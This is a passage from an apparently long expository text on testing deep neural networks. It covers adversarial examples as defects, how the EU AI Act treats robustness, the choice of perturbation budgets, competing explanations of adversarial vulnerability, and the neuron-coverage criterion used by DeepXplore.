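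*Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial examples both as a type of defect and as something that reveals problems with a network's robustness. These are different claims, because if an adversarial example reveals a problem, then the problem is the defect and the example is evidence of it.

Many testers think adversarial examples matter even when no one is attacking, although the word "adversarial" suggests otherwise. Zhang, Du and colleagues include wrong answers caused by noise that a sensor picks up. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for people who assess AI applications, places adversarial examples under robustness as "a special class of errors" and treats them as signs of model weaknesses that matter even without an attacker. On this view, the cat and dog network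 is defective because it relies on brightness, so a cloudy day could also cause wrong answers.

### What standards and law ask for

The IEEE defines robustness in terms of invalid inputs and stressful conditions, and adversarial examples fit that definition only loosely. An altered photograph has the right size and every pixel is in the permitted range, so a program that checks for invalid inputs would accept it. Zhang and colleagues' survey replaces invalid inputs with perturbations in its definition of robustness.

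Safety standards written for ordinary software were of little use for testing neural networks. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers and found that robustness was one of the five main themes. They judged that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, could not be used to verify neural networks because the version then in force did not recommend AI techniques. ISO and IEC have since published the first parts of a series, ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods.

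Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) sets out, Article 15(4) covers robustness to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", while Article 15(5) treats adversarial attacks as a cybersecurity matter. The Act's most direct requirement about adversarial examples is therefore, in the Act's terms, a cybersecurity requirement rather than a robustness requirement.

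Lawyers do not always distinguish robustness from cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to work as intended when people deliberately try to subvert it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that both require resilience against disruptions to performance. The difference still matters to testers. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the Act requires resilience to third parties who try to alter how a system performs, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes. A tester who counts every wrong answer within ε, regardless of what caused the change, applies a broader rule.

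Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a norm, a value of ε or a minimum robust accuracy. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the article into a list of checks. One is whether anyone has carried out adversarial testing, which a developer could pass and still have a fragile network.

Article 15 also does not bind anyone yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The 2028 date replaces 2 August 2027, which Digital Policy Alert gives as the date for these product systems under Article 6(1).

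Until a standard specifies numbers, developers have to state the requirement themselves. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) calls for them to define the circumstances in which a system must be robust and how robust it must be. In its example of a track detector, the developers may argue that adversarial attacks are not relevant to the intended use, provided that a team of experts in safety, AI and the application agrees. The same altered image could therefore violate one system's requirements but be irrelevant to another's.

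### Failures, faults and the problem of counting

One objection is that an adversarial example is an input, not a flaw in the system. Zhang and colleagues' survey supports this, since it places bugs in the data, the learning program or the software framework, and a picture given to the finished network is not part of any of these. In the older vocabulary of software testing, the wrong answer is the failure, and the fault is whatever makes the network fragile.

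Defenders of this view can answer the objection if they say that the defect is the network's lack of robustness, and that each adversarial example demonstrates it. Testers already accept defects that have no single location, so this answer holds even though a critic might reply that nobody can point to the defect. Speed, like robustness, is a non-functional requirement. If the museum's program took forty seconds to print each price, testers would report a defect, even if every line were correct and the delay came from the way the whole program worked.

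Counting the defects is harder. The cat and dog network has an enormous number of failing inputs within ε, 950 photographs with at least one failing input nearby, and a single cause, its reliance on brightness. All three counts are correct, but only the number of causes resembles what a programmer means by the number of bugs.

The number of failing inputs found depends heavily on the search. Sun and colleagues generated pairs of test inputs for one MNIST network under four coverage criteria, and the share of pairs that were adversarial examples ranged from 6.7% to 21.1%. On CIFAR-10, one of the criteria gave an average of 84.36%. The searches found failures, but these percentages are poor estimates of how many faults a network has.

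Counting the photographs that have a failing input nearby is more stable than counting the failing inputs themselves. The total can't exceed the size of the test set, because a thousand failures around one photograph count once. Robust accuracy is based on this count, but a developer still can't tell from it how many things to fix.

A large collection of adversarial examples can also miss whole kinds of failure. Zhang, Du and colleagues measured how confident networks were in their answers and how often the answers changed when some neurons were switched off at random. Adversarial examples from existing tools mostly had low confidence and unstable answers. The researchers then built a search for inputs that did not fit this pattern. On one CIFAR-10 network, 97.5% of these unusual inputs got past a mutation-based defence, which slightly alters the network and looks for answers that change,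 compared with 5.5% of the common kind. A tester using only the existing tools could have collected thousands of adversarial examples without finding the kind that this defence mostly missed.

### Who chooses ε

The museum decided for itself who gets a discount, but no such decision fixes ε. Sun and colleagues call the choice of ε problem-specific. In the cat and dog network, ε determines how many photographs an attacker can get misclassified. Suppose the averages of the 950 correctly classified photographs are spread evenly over their ranges. With an ε of 0.005, an attacker can then change the answer only for the tenth of these photographs whose averages are within 0.005 of the threshold.

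| ε | Correct answers that an attacker can change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95% |
| 0.005 | 10% | 85.5% |
| 0.025 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 0.06 | 100% | 0% |

If the requirement is 80% robust accuracy, the network passes at ε = 0.005 and fails at ε = 0.025. A person would recognise the animals equally well at either setting.

The *Guideline* suggests a better basis than convention for choosing ε. It ties robustness to the small disturbances that an application should handle under normal circumstances, and asks developers to specify the limits of those circumstances. A developer could measure how much a camera's readings vary and set ε accordingly.

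Even then, the requirement would be much stricter than the measurement suggests. Camera noise is more or less random, and random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones of the same size. A network could therefore break the requirement in a test but almost never fail because of camera noise. The requirement may still be right, but a developer who imposes it needs a reason to care about the worst case.

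### Small changes that alter the true label

The oracle assumes that no change within ε alters the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm found the closest training digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

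| Budget (L∞) | Altered by the algorithm | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 21% succeeded | 26% succeeded |
| ε = 0.4 | 37% succeeded | 88% succeeded |

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST. With perturbations that large, a network must sometimes still classify an image as a 3 to meet the robustness requirement, even when most people see a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues call an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label changes but the network's answer stays the same, the reverse of the usual kind. When a "3" has been altered into a "5", the robustness oracle gives the wrong verdict, because it passes a network that still answers "3" and fails one that correctly answers "5".

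This problem affects even networks with a mathematical guarantee. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any change within ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered within this budget, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the original labels stayed correct after any such change, and many of them did not.

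Training for robustness also made this kind of error more common. Among digits whose class had changed at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% and a PGD-trained network on none. These percentages come from a small number of images, but Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained for norm-bounded robustness were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than ordinary networks.

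A better measure of distance might solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building an ideal one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. The ideal measure would place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Anyone who had it could classify digits without error by keeping one labelled picture of each digit and giving each new picture the label of the nearest one.

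Testers have to work with imperfect norms. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can change the image by nearly 1 in L∞, because pixels at the digit's edge turn from black to white. But a change of 0.4 can turn it into a different digit, so no single ε allows all the harmless changes and excludes all the harmful ones.

The objection is strongest for large budgets. Tramèr and colleagues worry about CIFAR-10 defences that aim for ε = 32/255, four times the budget used by Mądry and colleagues. A wrong answer is still a clear failure when ε is too small for any change within it to alter the true label. But on MNIST, even networks trained with ε below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than an ordinary network.

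### Whether real attackers keep to small changes

Many papers justify the requirement by appealing to security. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and did not find a convincing one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down without knowing any machine learning.

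They also attacked the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ budget of ε = 0.3. Their attacks exceeded that budget. Changing only background pixels left the digits readable and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a straight line across a digit at a random angle also worked, after a median of 6 tries.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, the early work on norm budgets was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and researchers hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. But the best defences optimised the measure directly, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of change.

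The argument undermines the claim that meeting the robustness requirement makes a system secure. It is much weaker against the claim that breaking the requirement shows a defect, and Gilmer and colleagues say they are criticising only work motivated by security. A developer who wants a network to cope with poor light or a cheap camera can justify a robustness requirement without assuming an attacker.

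If security is the reason for requiring robustness, a loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures also matters. In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. PGD training makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on such pictures.

Goodfellow argues, in a part of the paper that gives his own view, that developers should weigh the two kinds of error by how often they expect an attacker. The CIFAR-10 figures of Mądry and colleagues allow a rough calculation. The ordinary network got 95.2% of unaltered pictures right, and suppose it gets none right under attack. The PGD-trained network got 87.3% and 45.8%. If a share p of all pictures comes from attackers, the two networks do equally well when

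95.2 × (1 − p) = 87.3 × (1 − p) + 45.8 × p,

which gives p ≈ 0.15. The robust network is the better choice only if attackers supply more than about 15% of the pictures and all errors cost the same. A spam filter may well face that many, but a program that sorts holiday photographs almost certainly does not.

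## The view that adversarial examples come from data or geometry rather than from a bug

The cat and dog network failed because it relied on brightness, which did help to tell the two animals apart, and not because of a programming mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real networks are vulnerable for much the same reason. The networks' training data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse, and ordinary training does not penalize a network for using them.

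Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of the data, or to the way a network packs information into its layers. Under any of these explanations, a network can fail to meet a robustness requirement even though its code is correct and its training went as planned.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define

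- usefulness as the average of y · f(x),
- robust usefulness as the average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach with a change δ within the budget.

A useful feature has an average usefulness above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero under attack, and non-robust if an attacker can push it below zero.

In the cat and dog example, suppose there are 500 photographs of each animal, with dogs labelled +1 and cats −1. The brightness feature is +1 if a photograph's average brightness is above 0.50 and −1 otherwise. It has the wrong sign for 25 photographs of each animal and the right sign for the other 950, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. At ε = 0.06, an attacker can give it the wrong sign every time. Suppose a second feature, ear shape, has the right sign for 900 photographs, and the attacker can reverse it for only 50 of those.

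| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.90 | −1.00 |
| Ear shape | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Ordinary training favours features only for how well they predict the label, so a classifier will rely on brightness rather than ears if brightness predicts better. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Their account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since two networks trained on similar data will probably learn the same fragile patterns.

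### A training set without non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the features of real photographs by hand, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a network with PGD, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. Take a training picture, such as a frog, and an unrelated one at random, such as a truck.
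3. Adjust the truck's pixels until the network's second-to-last layer has nearly the same activations as it had for the frog.
4. Label the result "frog", and do the same for every other training picture.
5. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test pictures.

Whatever the filter network ignores in the truck stays in the picture, but because the starting picture was chosen at random, it has no connection with the label "frog" and learning it does not help the new network. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The perturbation budgets below are in L2.

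| Training | Unaltered pictures | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the training algorithm does not produce fragile networks from every dataset. But the new network was still much less robust than the one used to filter the images.

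In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the filtering and found less robustness when they used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. One network trained on filtered pictures was 12.4% accurate under attack at an L∞ budget of 4/255. They conclude that the data cannot be the only source of the problem.

### Wrong labels that teach the right answers

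The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a new label t for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class on to the next.
3. Alter the picture slightly (in CIFAR-10, by at most 0.5 in L2) so that the network answers t.
4. Store the altered picture with the label t.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

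The new training set looks mislabeled to a person. Under the fixed rule, for example, every picture of a cat is labeled "deer". Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine kinds of animal.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
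| Altered pictures, labels by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on either dataset. The dataset with the fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned what cats look like would call every unaltered cat a deer and score close to 0%. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned much from changes that people can hardly see.

The researchers then trained five types of network on the set with the fixed rule. The types that learned most from it were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often. This result fits the idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features.

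### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

The random labels allow another explanation for the accuracy. A small change towards "cat" may add a faint trace of ordinary cat features, which helps predict the label when the visible animal is unrelated to it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such traces. The fixed rule excludes this explanation because it consistently pairs each visible animal with the same wrong label.

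A more serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for adversarial examples that exploit one network's peculiarities and nothing else. He trained a target network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same data with different random starts. To turn a picture x with the true label y into a t, he minimised

L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks.

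The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong answer, t. The second keeps the other networks on the right answer, so the search has to avoid any change that would push networks in general towards t. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| | PGD examples | Nakkiran's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
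| Fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on them: answers matching the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on them: answers matching the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the visible animals with their shifted labels and almost nothing from the small changes. So some adversarial examples contain no useful feature, and an attacker can find one for nearly every picture. Even with PGD examples, the new network's predictions matched the visible picture more often than the change, at least with this budget.

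Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features. Every picture is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The pixels are about −1 or 1, so a simple classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such pictures changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel, because it had bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

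Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They had claimed that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not remove all adversarial examples, because some come from features that help classify unaltered pictures. They had not meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer to other networks nor work as training data, as their account of transfer predicts.

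This reply seems right, but the claim that remains is much weaker than the original paper's title. Both kinds of adversarial example exist, even for the same network and picture. Nobody in this exchange measured how much of a network's fragility each kind accounts for.

### Whether non-robust features are real features

Nakkiran objects that, by definition, every dataset has non-robust features, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs such a feature by adding a useless, fragile signal to a useful, robust one. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows such features but reply that these can't explain their experimental result. If attacks reversed only the useless signal, networks trained on the relabelled pictures would have learned nothing that worked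 on the test set.

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything other than the task that produced them. They trained networks on filtered pictures in four ways. One used labels, and the other three worked without labels by matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. A simple classifier then used what each network had learned. Li and colleagues divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with unfiltered pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios.

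| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust features | 0.307 | 0.134 |

Li and colleagues found that non-robust features worked reasonably well for training with labels but badly for the other three learning methods, and they call these features shortcuts rather than real features. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different types of network trained with labels, but poorly between the four learning methods.

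Ilyas and colleagues required only that a feature correlate with the label, so the accuracies they reported remain valid. But the result is evidence against the idea that adversarial changes reveal something about frogs or trucks that people fail to see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. It reports that a classifier that could learn only from non-robust features scored well above chance on pictures in which only robust features were useful.

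### Limits that hold for any classifier

Researchers have proved that if the data meet certain conditions, every classifier must have adversarial examples, however it is trained. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start from the fact that if a region covers half of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every other point on the sphere is close to it.

They prove a similar result for pictures with pixels between 0 and 1. Choose a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible pictures. A random picture from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

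1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 for a class spread evenly over all possible pictures and 2 for one spread evenly over half of them. With U = 2 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.9%. On a 28-by-28-pixel image, a distance of ε = 1 is about 0.036 per pixel.

Real classes are far more concentrated, since nearly all possible pictures look like static. If each pixel in a class stays within half of its range, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 9.3, or 0.33 per pixel. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data rather than the number of dimensions.

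Their theorem also counts every small change that alters the classifier's answer, even if the true label changes too. When two classes together fill the whole space, even a perfect classifier must change its answer where they meet. For such data, the theorem shows that local robustness is impossible at most points, but not that every classifier makes mistakes.

Other results start from different assumptions. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) assumes that a generator turns random numbers into pictures, and finds that classifiers become easier to fool as the number of classes grows. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) emphasises codimension, which is the number of dimensions of the space of all pictures minus that of the surface on which real pictures lie. It also proves that no single model can be robust under every norm, which is another reason for a robustness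 requirement to specify a norm.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that geometry may limit robustness but doubt that such limits explain adversarial examples in practice, because adversarial training has produced reasonably robust networks on standard datasets.

### When robustness costs accuracy

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some data, no method could avoid such a loss. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong number and d weak ones. The strong number equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each weak number follows a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

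With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak number has the right sign about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak number by 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03, and the sign is then right about 0.1% of the time.

In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, one strong feature predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, and the attacker controls the weak features. A classifier with accuracy above 95% must get some inputs right when the strong feature is wrong, which it can do only by relying on the weak ones. They show that if ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. Ordinary accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the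 strong feature gets 95% on both.

More data would not help, but the result assumes that the robust feature is imperfect and that the attacker can reverse all the others. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training does not find it. Nobody knows which case CIFAR-10 resembles, so the loss of accuracy there may be unavoidable or may result from the training methods of the time. Tsipras and colleagues found that when there were few training pictures, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST.

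*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a network's error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error, the only part that consists of adversarial examples, is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can make it get wrong. The paper's training method, TRADES, lets developers weigh one against the other. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and, under the strongest attack they reported, a boundary error of 41.5%, for a total of 54.2%.

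### Networks that store more features than they have neurons

A more recent explanation is based on how networks represent features internally. A feature here is a property, such as "has wheels", that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but networks seem to store more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

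Two neurons can store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Raising one feature by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the other two by 0.5. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their interference adds up on the feature that decides the answer. The arithmetic resembles that of the linear explanation, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

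Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition explains adversarial examples, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable, apart from one dip. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness each affected the other.

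On ResNet18, an ordinary image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in a real network. Adversarially trained versions appeared to have less of it. They had to infer this from how well a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, could split the activations into individual features. They acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

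In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied small classifiers whose correct answers they could calculate exactly. They predicted the best attack from the angles between the class directions, and the changes that PGD found matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the middle layer had as many numbers as there were classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. Attack transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

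Their results on photographs are weaker. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. When that layer had two numbers for ten classes, the overlap between classes predicted the pattern of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded, so overlap in that layer explains little about those attacks. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

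### A broken requirement without a faulty neuron

A network that breaks a robustness requirement is defective under any of these explanations, but what a developer would have to repair depends on which explanation is correct.

If non-robust features cause adversarial examples, the data may be correct, and the algorithm did what the developers asked, which was only to be accurate. Similarly, if the museum had asked its programmer only to get most prices right, a program that charged visitors of 65 the wrong price could still have met the request. The fault is then in the training objective, which adversarial training changes.

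The failures on Nakkiran's black and white pictures are closer to an ordinary bug, since correct labels or a shorter training run would prevent them. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, however, no repair is possible, and no classifier can meet a requirement of both 99% ordinary accuracy and 80% robust accuracy.

This is a problem for coverage. Covering a program's statements helps because a test cannot reveal a faulty line without running it. Covering neurons would help in the same way if some neurons held the fault and ordinary tests left them inactive. But the cat and dog network could compute average brightness with a single neuron. One ordinary photograph of a dog would activate that neuron and bring neuron coverage to 100%, and the network would classify the photograph correctly. The neuron would do the same calculation if an attacker darkened the picture.

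With superposition, the weakness lies in the angles between directions that many neurons share, so no single neuron is at fault there either. Adversarial examples can still measurably change a network's activity. In the last stage of ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active features on unaltered pictures, 351 after PGD, and only 128 after the fast gradient sign method. These are features that the autoencoder extracted, not neurons, but the counts suggest that a coverage criterion based on unusual combinations of activity would work better than one based on neurons that no test has activated.

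## The view that a coverage metric should respond to adversarial examples

Many testers expect a good coverage metric to rise when someone adds adversarial examples to a set of tests. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Errors survive testing when they lie in behaviour that no test has exercised.
2. Adversarial examples are known errors that the ordinary test set missed.
3. A metric that measures exercised behaviour should therefore rise when adversarial examples join the tests.
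4. A search for inputs that raise the metric should then find more errors.

A metric that rises with adversarial examples someone else has found could still be a poor guide to finding new ones, so it could pass the check in step 3 and fail in step 4.

Pei and colleagues explain step 1 with a program that fails only on the input 0xdeadbeef, one value among more than four billion, so random tests will almost certainly miss the failure. They then imagine a network with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects the colour red. A picture of a clown might activate both and cause the network to classify the picture as a car, but few test pictures contain a red nose.

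The clown example fits step 1 but not the metric Pei and colleagues then proposed, which counts neurons one at a time. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the other neuron, so those two pictures cover both neurons without a clown.

### Neuron coverage

With a threshold t, the formula for neuron coverage is

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons).

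Here T is the set of tests and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. Huang and colleagues compare the metric to statement coverage, with neurons in place of statements. In some experiments, Pei and colleagues first rescaled the outputs within each layer, separately for each input, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1.

Suppose a layer has six neurons and the test set has two pictures, A and B.

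| | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | n₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original output | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, original output | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0, the pictures activate n₁, n₃, n₄ and n₅, so coverage is 4 of 6, or 67%. With the same network and tests but a threshold of 0.75, they activate only n₁, so coverage is 1 of 6, or 17%.

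Pei and colleagues' printed formula has the symbol for "for all" where it should have the one for "for at least one". Read literally, it counts only the neurons that every input activates. Coverage at a threshold of 0 would then be 1 of 6, and adding a test could never raise it. In their account of the experiments, a neuron counts as covered if at least one input activates it. *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing networks for robustness, uses the same definition.

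Pei and colleagues compared the neurons that pairs of handwritten digits activated in a 268-neuron network, to show that neuron coverage reflects what a network has learned. Each digit activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 activated neurons, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits. A test set with images of only one digit will therefore probably miss neurons that other digits activate. The comparison does not show whether a correctly classified 3 and a misclassified 3 activate different neurons, a question that matters more for finding errors.

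### A search for disagreement and new neurons

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, tests several networks trained for the same task. It needs no labels, because if two networks give different answers to the same picture, at least one of them is wrong. The search works like this:

1. Take an input that all the networks assign to the same class c.
2. Pick one network j at random, and a neuron n that no input has activated yet.
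3. Change the input in small gradient steps that raise Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·fₙ(x).
4. When the networks disagree, save the input and record which neurons it activated.

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. Suppose three networks each give "car" a probability of 0.9, the neuron's output is 0, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1. The sum starts at 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. If a change to the picture moves the probabilities to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 and the neuron's output to 2, the sum rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5.

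For images, Pei and colleagues allowed only changes that imitate different lighting, an object blocking part of the camera, or dirt on the lens. These changes can be much larger than the usual perturbation budget allows, so some of the resulting inputs are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. In one case, a driving network turned left correctly on a photograph of a road but steered into the guardrail on a slightly darker version.

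DeepXplore started from 2,000 inputs for each of fifteen networks and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. This shows that the search works, but not that neuron coverage helped. To test whether it did, Pei and colleagues ran the search on MNIST with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0).

| Run | Disagreements, without → with | Neuron coverage, without → with | Average distance from the starting picture, without → with |
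|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 → 776 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 → 680 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 → 658 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 |

With the coverage term, the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues accept this because many disagreements can have the same root cause, and they argue that the inputs became more diverse. But they measured diversity by how far each new picture was from its starting picture, and in this experiment the search could only brighten or darken the whole picture. A greater distance may therefore mean only that the search changed the brightness more, so the evidence that coverage led to different kinds of error is weak.

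DeepXplore's retraining experiment is closer to practical use. Adding 100 of DeepXplore's inputs to the training data of three MNIST networks improved average accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding 100 adversarial or randomly chosen inputs. But DeepXplore searched jointly for disagreements between networks and for higher coverage, so the gain could come from the disagreements rather than the coverage.

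Pei and colleagues also compared the neuron coverage of equally large sets of inputs. On average, DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, so the adversarial examples covered hardly more than the random inputs. Pei and colleagues saw this as a weakness of adversarial examples, which they believed left most of a network's rules untested. A year later, another group saw a similar result as a weakness of neuron coverage.

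### Finer criteria from DeepGauge

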